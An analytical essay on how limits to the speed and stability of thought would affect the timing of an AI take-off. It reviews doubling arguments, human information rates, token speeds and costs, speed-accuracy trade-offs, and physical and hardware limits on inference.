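# Limits on the Speed and Stability of Thought, and What They Imply for the Timing of an AI Take-off

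## What a limit on thought would mean for an AI take-off

An AI take-off is the rise of artificial intelligence from roughly human ability to far above it. Its timing is how long that rise takes, and estimates differ enormously. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, describes a "soft" take-off as one that lasts years or decades, in contrast to a fast or "hard" one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow take-off as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days.

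Forecasts of a fast take-off usually depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion. He argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would far exceed human intelligence.

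The idea now appears in near-term forecasts. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that he has reluctantly come to see a 60% or greater chance that an AI system could build its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes from a model of research effort that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create far more advanced ones within months, even without more computing power. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* also focuses on software, because developers can use a better algorithm to train the next AI almost immediately, while a better chip design takes a long time to produce at scale.

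Such forecasts assume that a mind can run much faster than a human one, or do far more thinking in total, and still think well. If that is wrong, a take-off predicted to last months could take years or stall partway.

### Faster, better, more numerous

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three ways he thought a mind could be superhuman. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do tasks that are beyond other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it.

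Faster thinking and more thinkers both produce more thinking per year, but only speed shortens serial work, in which each step must follow the last. Parallel work can be divided among many workers or copies. In the reading-group guide's example, one person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. A fast mind can also do parallel work by taking the parts in turn, and it loses less time to communication. According to the guide, one possible advantage of groups is that their members bring different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system could in principle vary its approach too.

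Subjective time is the amount of thinking a mind has done, measured by how long a human would need to do it. A mind running at ten times human speed does ten subjective years of thinking in one calendar year. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* describes a scenario with perhaps 100 million human-equivalent AI workers, soon afterwards running at ten times human speed or more. At ten times human speed, they would together do a billion subjective years of work in a calendar year, but no single line of thought would be longer than ten subjective years. What such a workforce could achieve depends heavily on whether AI research is limited by the total amount of work or by the need for long lines of thought.

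### The doubling argument

The simplest argument that speed could make a take-off abrupt comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay that contains it under the title *Staring Into The Singularity*. He began from the observation that computing speed doubles about every two years. Those are two years of work by researchers, so if the researchers are themselves AIs running on the computers, the relevant unit is two subjective years. The first doubling after AI reaches human level takes two calendar years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. After $N$ doublings the elapsed time is

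$$2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2^{N-1}}\right) = 4\left(1 - 2^{-N}\right) \text{ years},$$

which never exceeds four years however large $N$ becomes. This is singular growth, meaning growth that would pass every finite level before a fixed date. It differs in kind from exponential growth, which keeps accelerating but has a finite value on every date. The computer scientist Toby Walsh complains that the two often run together: Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, notes that many proponents of a technological "singularity" argue only for the exponential kind.

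Later writers trace the argument to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, but his model works differently. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, made growth depend on the number of researchers, with no change in how fast each one thinks. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, set to 1 at the start. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and $R$ the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then

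$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

Money buys researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff chose $A = (\ln 2)/4$, so that the human community alone would halve the price of computing every four years. Combining the equations gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R,$$

and the squared term sends $c$ to infinity at a finite date for any positive $R$. At $R = 1$, where a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equal of the whole human community, the date arrives after 4.6 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and at a hundredth 21.5. So a hundredfold cut in the budget delays the end point less than fivefold. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity itself. He remarked that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he settled for a hundredfold growth in the research community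 over about 11 years.

A cap on how fast any one mind can think would stop Yudkowsky's series, which relies on speed, but would not affect Solomonoff's equations. A shortage of parallel work would weaken Solomonoff's model and other forecasts that rely on copies, because ten thousand artificial scientists help only if there are ten thousand useful things to do at once.

Yudkowsky's version has three unstated premises, and relaxing each one changes the result differently. The figures here are simple arithmetic on his series.

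- Speed can rise without limit. Suppose instead that minds can never run faster than 16 times human speed. The series reaches that point after four doublings, at 3.75 years, and from then on research proceeds at 16 subjective years per calendar year. The infinity has gone, though the pace would still be startling to anyone watching.
- The research is all thought. Suppose that three months of every two-year round go on something that thinking cannot hurry, such as manufacturing the new chips. Ten doublings then take about six years instead of four, and every later round takes at least three months. Growth becomes roughly exponential and no longer singular.
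- The minds keep working properly at any speed. Each round contains two subjective years however short it looks on the calendar, so ten doublings mean twenty years of thinking. A mind that could reason soundly for only one subjective year would reach that point in under nine hours if it ran at a thousand times human speed.

Yudkowsky later gave up the argument from hardware trends, according to a footnote in David Chalmers's early analysis of the subject. Yudkowsky's later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* asks how much development of the next generation of computers would slow down if Intel's engineers had to work on machines from 1998. He thinks it would be quite wrong to expect progress to fall back to roughly its 1998 level. He did not measure this, but his judgement fits the suspicion that faster tools are a poor substitute for faster researchers.

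Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, is more sympathetic to the general reasoning. If two subjective years of work yield a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and this continues indefinitely, then infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years. Physics rules this out, but Chalmers argues that the limit matters less than it seems because human thought is probably far from what physics allows. A process that stopped at the physical limits would still have gone far past human ability.

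### Speed without intelligence

Minds can speed up without becoming any more intelligent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources and an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. His paper *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) illustrates the difference with a simulated world whose inhabitants are software minds. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings by the same factor, the inhabitants notice nothing, because every clock in the simulation speeds up with them. They could detect the change only by observing the outside world, which would appear to slow down. If the speed-up followed Yudkowsky's schedule, an endless future for the inhabitants would fit into a finite period of outside time, even if none of them ever became more intelligent.

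Real AI researchers, by contrast, would think faster while laboratories, chip factories and human colleagues carried on at the old pace. Hutter argues that an agent that speeds up alone has more time to reflect on each observation, which should improve its decisions, but receives less new information per unit of its own time. He suspects that there is a limit to what more reflection on the same limited information can achieve, but concedes that this is much less clear than the opposite point, that a mind with limited computing power can use only so much information.

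Walsh puts the objection more bluntly, adapting an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This counts against treating speed as a substitute for ability, but it has less force against Yudkowsky's argument, which begins with minds that can already do the research. Faster versions of those minds would finish the same research sooner, so whatever it can produce would also come sooner.

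Hutter and Forethought disagree about whether intelligence could take off without more hardware. Hutter thought an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even with better algorithms, but offered no data. Forethought compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and finds that the software has probably improved faster. This is better evidence than an intuition, but it comes from a period when humans did the research and computing power was also growing.

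### Where limits on thought belong among the obstacles

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion needs what he calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He lists structural obstacles that could defeat it. We might already be near the upper limit in the space of possible minds. Take-off might fail, because humans are not quite capable of building anything more intelligent than themselves. Returns might diminish with each generation. He adds the worry that improvement by small steps could end at a local maximum, a design that no small change improves even though much better designs exist elsewhere. (Hutter counts this as a fourth structural obstacle.)

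Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, which compounds to a total of about 21%. Infinitely many generations fit into the four years described earlier because each takes half as long as the last. If the gains also halve, a take-off might run through its generations at great speed and finish only slightly above where it started. Chalmers replies that small differences in ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design, and that a limited gain in intelligence with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

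It is hard to tell from data whether returns are diminishing, because the answer can depend on the scale used. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that chess programs' Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. Returns therefore diminished when measured in Elo points. But every extra 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so those odds grew exponentially over the same period. Walsh makes the general point that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. It is better to forecast something with a natural unit, such as months of research saved.

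Chalmers is fairly confident that the other structural obstacles will not prevent a take-off. He would be surprised if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound on intelligence. He also thinks a permanent dead end is unlikely because the space of possible minds has so many dimensions, especially for designers who can jump to a distant design that looks promising. Hutter is less sure about the upper bound. His preferred formal measure of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, has a perfect score, and he doubts that humans are near it but cannot rule it out. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, by contrast, finds no meaningful upper bound in the known limits to prediction and considers it plausible that AI systems could become major actors within days or weeks.

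Chalmers also lists obstacles that have nothing to do with the structure of minds. The abilities that improve might not be the ones people care about, or a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention might stop the process. He thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle. A forecast of an AI take-off therefore has to account for more than the limits of thought.

Three kinds of limit would affect a take-off differently. With a limit on speed, the same generations of AI would arrive later. This doesn't undermine Chalmers's conclusion, because he treats speed and intelligence as independent, but it does weaken his timing, because he supports the claim that superintelligence would follow "soon after" by supposing that the AIs run on much faster hardware than brains. A ceiling on ability limits how far a take-off can go but has little bearing on how quickly it gets there.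 The effect of a limit on stability, which is a mind's capacity to keep reasoning soundly and pursuing the same aims as it runs longer, grows larger or is modified, is the hardest to classify. If instability is mild, developers can restart and check their systems, which causes a delay much like that of a speed limit. If it worsens with every improvement, gains shrink from one generation to the next or stop altogether, and the effect is closer to a ceiling.

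We can therefore estimate the generation time, which is how long one round of self-improvement takes, by starting with the speed ratio. This is how many times faster than a skilled human an AI finishes the same piece of thinking at equal quality. We also estimate how far better hardware could raise that ratio. We then account for the share of research that waits on something other than thought. Finally, we use evidence about stability from human minds, long AI runs and successive generations of AI to estimate how much of the remaining speed is usable.

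## Expressing an AI's thinking speed in human terms

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor switches about two billion times a second. People often use this ratio of ten million as a rough guide to how much faster a machine could think. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the hardware advantages Bostrom lists for a digital mind include components that are ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster.

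These figures are for individual components, so the ratio between them is of little use for comparing speeds of thought until we know how many neuron firings or processor clock ticks a thought takes.

Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates how many clock ticks a language model takes to write one token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model has to finish each token before it can begin the next. Erdil's example is Nvidia's A100, an AI chip whose clock runs at 1.41 GHz. Matrix multiplication is the basic operation in these models, and even a small one takes the chip at least 4.5 microseconds. Each multiplication takes about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work anywhere near full capacity. A model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer must do 200 of them in a row, which takes 20 milliseconds and gives 50 tokens a second. Each token therefore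 takes about 28 million ticks.

People also need many neuron firings per word, though far fewer than the chip's clock cycles per word. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives 160 words a minute as a comfortable pace for a spoken presentation. A neuron firing at 200 Hz would fire 75 times during each word. At about four tokens to three words, Erdil's model writes roughly 38 words a second. That is only 14 times the speaker's pace, even though the chip's clock is seven million times faster than the neuron.

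Erdil concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. He notes that, by common estimates, the brain does the equivalent of roughly $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's later H100 chip. Generating a token takes $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ operations, so the brain's $10^{15}$ operations would be enough to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He prefers to compare the total computation that AIs and humans perform. This measure suits parallel work, but it doesn't show how long one line of thought takes, and it hides large differences between tasks. A commenter on the post estimates that a model is about 20 times as fast as a fast typist at writing text, and at least ten billion times as fast at multiplying 32-bit integers.

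### Bits per second

Zheng and Meister tried to put all human behaviour on one scale. Their unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. They estimate how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignore variations that make no difference to the task (such as how hard a typist hits a key), and convert the number of options into bits. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so

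$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

Few people type that fast. The New York Times (2024) gives an average of 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second.

Other activities give similar rates. Speech at 160 words a minute comes to 13 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, which hardly involves the hands, and then solves it without looking. One record holder took in the cube's 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. Memory champions absorb about 5 bits a second from pages of binary digits and about 18 from a shuffled pack of cards. Expert video gamers move their fingers much faster than typists, but they choose among fewer keys and also reach about 10 bits a second.

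Zheng and Meister give no reason to treat this rate as a general limit on thought. Such a limit would weigh heavily against a fast take-off. The senses gather at least a billion bits a second, and they regard the gap between that rate and the rate of behaviour as unexplained. They reject the idea that neurons are too noisy or too redundant to do better, and they point out that a realistic model of a decision-making circuit needs only 2,000 simulated neurons. They find an evolutionary explanation more promising. Early brains steered a body that could be in only one place, so they had no use for several trains of thought at once, and human thinking may have inherited this design. Machines do not share that ancestry, and Zheng and Meister expect machines with cognition at kilobits per second.

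*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept the limit for deliberate thought but argue that it doesn't apply to the unconscious control of movement, which in their view occupies most of our neurons and handles most of the information we process. This matters for robotics, but much less for a forecast about research, which is deliberate. The paper also cites a study of 17 languages that puts speech at about 39 bits a second, three times Zheng and Meister's figure for the same activity. The difference presumably comes from how much of the predictability of language each calculation removes. We should trust such rates only to within a factor of a few.

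Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all the existing estimates come from people acting through a natural body on a fixed task, so they don't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. The speedcubing result is some evidence against such a stream, because the rate stays about the same when movement hardly matters. But Zheng and Meister concede that nobody can directly test whether a brain takes in more than its owner can report, since every test relies on behaviour.

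For AI, the information rate has a more basic weakness. It depends on how quickly choices come out, regardless of how much thinking went into them, and in research the thinking is most of the work. A model writing 80 tokens a second produces about 60 words, or 300 characters. At one bit per character, that is 300 bits a second, or 30 times the expert typist's rate. A random number generator would beat both without thinking at all. A mathematician who works for a year and then announces that a conjecture is true has delivered one bit.

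### Words per second

Counting words is a closer measure of thinking, at least for models that reason by writing out intermediate steps. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used this measure in *What will GPT 2030 look like*, his 2023 forecast of the language models of 2030. He put human thought at 380 words a minute and the average word at 1.33 tokens. In early April 2023, he measured OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1,200 words a minute, about three times the human rate, and the more capable GPT-4 at 370, about the same as a person. GPT-4 had reached about 540 by the time he published.

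Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a range from half to twenty times. He thought developers could go faster by running fewer copies, though he expected little practical benefit from going much faster. Under his scheme, a model runs $k^2$ times faster if its owner accepts a $k$-fold cut in the total text the hardware produces. With $k = 5$, five times human speed becomes 125 times, at five times the cost per token. He estimated that the developer of such a model could have 1.8 million copies each do a year of human-speed work in 2.4 months, or 360,000 copies each do a year of it in three days. He also warned against picturing the model as a sped-up human, because it would fail at some tasks that people find easy and master others that they find hard.

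Speeds in late 2026 are already in that range. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, a listing for the quicker version of OpenAI's flagship model, shows a median of 84 tokens a second on live traffic. That is about 3,800 words a minute, or ten times Steinhardt's rate for human thought. LiteLLM's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation of a library for calling AI models, describes the fast version as up to 2.5 times quicker than the standard one. If customers get the full speedup, the standard version produces about 34 tokens a second, roughly four times the speed of human thought. By his own measure, Steinhardt's central estimate for 2030 therefore roughly matches speeds in 2026.

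Other yardsticks give very different ratios for the same 84 tokens a second:

| Human activity | Words per minute | Ratio | Source of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, average | 51 | 74 | The New York Times |
| Typing, advanced | 120 | 32 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speaking to an audience | 160 | 24 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading non-fiction | 238 | 16 | Xie and Alanwar |
| Thinking | 380 | 10 | *What will GPT 2030 look like* |

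A claim that an AI "thinks 70 times faster than a human" could be based on human typing speed, so readers should check what was compared. The bottom row is the fairest of these comparisons for reasoning, but it still assumes that people think in words. Xie and Alanwar describe good evidence that much of human thought doesn't need words. People who have lost most of their language after damage to the left side of the brain can still do arithmetic and algebra, and adults who report little inner speech do worse on verbal memory and rhyming but equally well on other tasks. The assumption is also doubtful for machines, because some models reason in internal numerical states without writing each step as text, and on several tasks they outperform models that reason in words.

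### What extra speed costs

To estimate how fast one model thinks, forecasters need the speed of a single stream of text rather than a provider's total output. Steinhardt made this distinction in an earlier post, *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, about the computation that produces a single token. If 1,000 of these computations run in parallel and each takes a second, total output is 1,000 tokens per second, but each stream grows by only one token per second. Providers charge extra for a faster stream.

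OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists standard prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and fast mode costs twice as much. At 84 tokens a second, an hour of uninterrupted output is about 300,000 tokens and costs around $30 in fast mode, excluding input. That hour is equivalent to ten hours of human thinking by Steinhardt's measure, so each human-equivalent hour costs about $3.

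Paying more doesn't buy much more speed than this. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists guaranteed minimum speeds of 50 to 100 tokens a second for many models, although their output prices range from $0.80 to $75 per million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before Astra, has a minimum of 80 tokens a second at $40 per million. Luna, a much cheaper model in the same family, has a minimum of 100. So customers who pay the higher prices are mostly buying a more capable model. Other developers may charge more for speed. TopAIHubs' *Anthropic* listing puts the fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the standard price, though TopAIHubs is a directory of AI tools and so weaker evidence than the developer's own price list.

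According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, spreading the work over more chips would quadruple the speed for every doubling of the cost per token if signals between the chips took no time. This is the same trade-off as Steinhardt's, with $k = 2$. By comparison, OpenAI's customers pay double for at most 2.5 times the speed. Prices include profit and reflect demand, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable, but Epoch also identifies communication delays between chips as a critical bottleneck.

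Specialised chips are another way to speed up models. In *LLMs can be faster*, the essayist Gwern Branwen discusses Groq and Cerebras, companies whose hardware generates tokens with very little delay. He thought they seemed far behind Nvidia and AMD, but valued their demonstrations because they made very fast intelligence easier to imagine, and no law of nature limits thought to human speed. Steinhardt's 125-fold speed-up would require about 1,050 tokens a second, more than twelve times the speed of Astra's fast mode.

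### The same task at the same quality

The true speed ratio is the time a skilled person takes to do a task divided by the time an AI takes to do it equally well. Measuring it this way avoids having to decide what counts as a word of thought, and can give a much lower number than a ratio based on token speed.

Suppose a model emits tokens 50 times faster than a person speaks. Speech at 160 words a minute is about 3.5 tokens a second, so the model writes about 177 tokens a second. A skilled engineer solves a problem in half an hour, talking through it aloud the whole time, and uses the equivalent of 6,400 tokens. The model needs 64,000 tokens to solve the same problem because it explores more dead ends and checks itself more often. It finishes in six minutes, so its speed ratio is 5.

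In general, a model that writes $s$ times faster and needs $m$ times as many tokens has a ratio of $s/m$. Unreliability can lower this ratio further. If only half of the model's attempts succeed, it needs two on average, and the ratio falls to 2.5 even when a test catches the failures instantly. If an engineer has to spend ten minutes checking each attempt, the two attempts take 32 minutes, which is slightly slower than the person working alone, even though the model writes 50 times faster than a person speaks. Running both attempts at once would save six minutes of waiting, but the engineer would still need 20 minutes to check them.

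According to a comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a chess program on a home computer in 1997 needed orders of magnitude more thinking time to match the best human players. Deep Blue played at about the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at normal speed, but it ran on a supercomputer. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. The home programs examined positions far faster than any grandmaster, but their speed ratio at grandmaster-quality play was well below one.

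Timing requires paying skilled people for hours or days, and someone has to judge whether two results are equally good. The resulting ratio applies only to the kind of task tested, so one measured on short coding exercises may be badly wrong for designing a new training method. A task the AI can't complete has no ratio, and the AI is more likely to fail at longer tasks. Even so, an uncertain ratio for real research tasks is more useful in a take-off estimate than an exact count of tokens.

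### Why accuracy takes time

Equal quality matters in this definition because almost any mind can go faster by accepting more mistakes. Human readers take in 28 to 45 bits a second, according to Xie and Alanwar, and comprehension suffers above that rate. Developers now let customers choose how to balance speed against accuracy. Astra has five effort settings, from low to max, and higher settings allow it more reasoning before it answers. A claim about its speed means little unless it includes the setting and the error rate.

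The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the trade exactly for a simple case in the 1940s. Suppose a researcher must decide which of two hypotheses is true, and they start out equally likely. Observations arrive one at a time, each favouring one hypothesis or the other by a noisy amount. In Wald's sequential test, the researcher keeps a running total of the evidence and stops as soon as the odds are strong enough. If the acceptable error rate is $\varepsilon$, that means stopping when the odds reach $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ to one in either direction. The average number of observations is then approximately

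$$\bar{n} = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{D},$$

where $D$ is the average amount by which one observation shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the truth. For an error rate of 5% the top of the fraction is 2.65, and for 1% it is 4.50. Cutting errors from 5% to 1% therefore takes about 1.7 times the evidence.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, so the trade between speed and accuracy limits any hardware. A faster processor may get through each observation sooner, and a cleverer analyst may extract more from it and so raise $D$, but neither changes the factor of 1.7. Suppose an AI makes such decisions ten times faster than an expert but errs 5% of the time, against the expert's 1%. Once it gathers enough evidence to match the expert's accuracy, it is about six times faster.

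This limit is mild. Cutting the error rate from 5% to one in a million takes only about five times as much evidence, because the amount needed grows logarithmically as the error rate falls. But Wald's formula assumes that the observations are independent. A model that thinks for longer about the same data may repeat an early mistake, in which case the extra time improves accuracy less than the formula suggests, and possibly not at all.

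Research also involves making many decisions in sequence. If a project depends on 20 such decisions, and a mistake in any of them ruins it, a mind with a 5% error rate succeeds only 36% of the time, while one with a 1% error rate succeeds 82% of the time. An AI that takes 1.7 times as long over each decision to cut its error rate from 5% to 1% would therefore usually reach a sound result sooner than a faster one that has to start again after mistakes.

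## Finding how much faster the hardware could run a mind

Better hardware can raise the speed ratio without losing accuracy, because the same model goes through the same steps in less time. The laws of physics limit how large this speedup can be. The properties of ordinary matter limit it further, and the memory and wiring of current AI chips limit it further still.

### Energy and heat

Quantum mechanics limits how quickly any system can move from one state to another that is clearly distinct from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a system with average energy $E$, counted from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

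$$\Delta t = \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E}$$

for such a change, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant, about $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer can do at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations a second.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd applied this bound to a one-kilogram computer. If all its mass became energy and all that energy went into computing, it could do $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second. Spreading the energy over more components slows each one but leaves the total unchanged, so the same energy could support one very fast line of thought or many slow ones. Lloyd doesn't claim that anyone could build such a machine, whose memory would resemble a plasma at a billion degrees. Even with one error in every $10^{10}$ operations, removing the errors would take $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, roughly the output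 of the Sun.

*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that quantum computers already reach the Margolus-Levitin bound if $E$ includes only the energy of the interactions that carry out each operation. That energy is tiny, so they are still slow. According to the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017), the physicist Stephen Jordan has also argued that energy alone doesn't determine how fast a computer can run.

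Chemistry sets a more useful limit. At $10^{15}$ changes a second, the formula requires about one electronvolt per change, which is close to the energy that holds molecules together. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a review of the limits and consequences of faster computing, Sandberg (2018) puts the limit for molecular machinery near this rate, because above it the material starts to break up. He estimates that computers at the time switched about five orders of magnitude more slowly.

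The size of this gap depends on what we count as a switch. Sandberg notes that single semiconductor devices can switch in about a picosecond, only a thousand times slower than the molecular limit. The clock of Nvidia's A100 chip is about 700,000 times slower than the limit, because each tick has to allow time for a chain of switches. Either way, physics gives little reason to think that thought cannot go much faster than it does now. If thinking sped up in proportion to switching, making switching 100,000 times faster would take a model from ten times human speed to a million times.

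Heat is a separate constraint. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is $2.87 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2023, translated from a 2018 paper) gives a figure of about $10^{-17}$ joules for one switch in a computer of 2018, some 3,500 times the minimum. Takahashi estimates that an arithmetic operation at Landauer's limit would use roughly $10^{-18}$ joules, and that the brain does $10^{16}$ calculations a second on ten watts. On these figures, a ten-watt machine at Landauer's limit could do a thousand times as many calculations a second as a brain. He concludes that going far beyond human performance on conventional computers would take a great deal of energy.

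Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that destroy information. Lloyd describes Charles Bennett's 1973 discovery that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps, which have no minimum heat. Correcting errors still produces heat, because it requires erasing the incorrect bits. Takahashi is unsure when practical reversible machines will arrive, so forecasts for the next decade should assume that faster thinking means more heat to remove.

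### Why size costs speed

Nothing travels faster than light, so the parts of a fast mind have to be close together. Light covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond, but only 300 nanometres in the $10^{-15}$ seconds that one switch takes at the molecular limit. Sandberg thinks matter can probably store about one bit per atom. A diamond cube 300 nanometres across contains about five billion atoms, so it could hold roughly 0.6 gigabytes, far less than a leading language model needs. A mind running at the molecular limit could therefore reach only a small part of its memory at each step.

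Takahashi attributes the brain's response time of about 100 milliseconds to its size and the speed of its nerve signals. A signal moving at 100 metres a second crosses 10 cm of brain in a millisecond, which leaves time for about 100 crossings per response. For illustration, the table shows how long other systems would take if they also needed 100 crossings, though a different design could need more or fewer. Sandberg says signals in optical fibre travel at 70% of the speed of light.

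| System | Signal | One crossing | 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 10 cm | Nerve impulse | 1 ms | 0.1 s |
| Machine, 10 cm | Light | 0.33 ns | 33 ns |
| Data centre, 300 m | Optical fibre | 1.4 µs | 0.14 ms |
| Earth's diameter, 12,700 km | Light | 42 ms | 4.2 s |
| Halfway round the Earth, 20,000 km | Optical fibre | 95 ms | 9.5 s |

The 10 cm machine could run a mind three million times faster than the brain does. A mind spread across a data centre could respond 700 times faster than a person, but one spread across the planet would need several seconds for a response that takes a person a tenth of a second. The planet-wide mind would have to think slowly as a whole or let its local parts act without waiting for the rest, in which case it would behave more like many minds than one.

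Takahashi considers a compromise in which an AI places copies of itself in distant locations in advance and communicates with them based on predictions of how the situation will change. When the connection between copies fails, each has to wait or risk acting on outdated information, which is a well-known problem in distributed computing. He infers an upper limit on how much computing power can contribute to a decision within a given time, however many copies there are.

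A small machine avoids these delays but is harder to cool. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), Ma and Patterson, of Google, discuss stacking memory and processors vertically to shorten the distance between them. The stack has less surface for heat to escape through, and they mention lowering the processors' clock speed as one remedy.

### Why a language model writes one token at a time

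Current language models are far from any of these limits. They generate text one token at a time because each token becomes part of the input for the next. They read a prompt much faster because all its tokens already exist, so the chips can process them together.

For each token, the model multiplies its input by its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights are far too large to fit in the memory beside the chip's arithmetic units, so the chip fetches them from separate memory for every token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a small model with seven billion weights, which occupy 14 GB. An A100 reads about 2 TB a second, so it needs 7 milliseconds to read the weights for each token and can generate at most 145 tokens a second for one user. Its arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000 tokens a second, so they spend nearly all their time waiting for memory.

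Developers can divide the weights among many chips, which then read their shares at the same time. But each chip's share yields only part of the answer for each layer of the model, and the next layer needs the total. The chips have to exchange and add up their partial results, usually at least twice per layer. The time per token is then roughly

$$t = \frac{W}{nB} + X\tau,$$

where $W$ is the size of the active weights (those the model uses for a given token), $n$ is the number of chips, $B$ is how fast each chip reads its memory, $X$ is the number of exchanges and $\tau$ is the time each exchange takes.

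Suppose a model has 100 GB of active weights and runs on 64 chips, each reading 8 TB a second. Reading the weights takes 0.2 milliseconds per token. If the model has 100 layers with two exchanges between chips in each, and an exchange takes 2 microseconds, communication adds 0.4 milliseconds. At 0.6 milliseconds per token, the model produces about 1,700 tokens a second, or 200 times the speed of human thought by Steinhardt's measure.

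The memory speed in this example is realistic. According to Ma and Patterson, Nvidia's Blackwell chips have eight stacks of memory, and each stack of that generation can deliver up to 1.25 TB a second, for a peak of 10 TB. The newer Rubin generation reaches about 16 TB. The exchange time is much less certain, and it makes more difference:

| Time per exchange | Basis | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
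| 24 µs | Epoch AI's formula for 64 H100 chips in eight machines | 200 |
| 5.1 µs | Standard method, measured on eight H200 chips | 820 |
| 2.4 µs | Improved method, measured on eight H200 chips | 1,460 |
| 2 µs | The example above | 1,680 |
| 1.5 µs | Nvidia researchers' assumption for more than 16 chips | 2,020 |
| 0.2 µs | Nvidia researchers' assumption for fewer than 16 chips | 4,250 |

The measurements come from *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to speed up these exchanges. In the standard method, the chips check that all of them are ready before sending data and check again afterwards. These checks take 3.15 of the 5.1 microseconds. The new method starts sending immediately, tests whether the data was ready and repeats the exchange if it wasn't. It also alternates between two storage areas, so that no chip overwrites data that another is still reading. Light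 travels about 730 metres in 2.4 microseconds, so distance is not the main problem and there is still a lot of room for better engineering.

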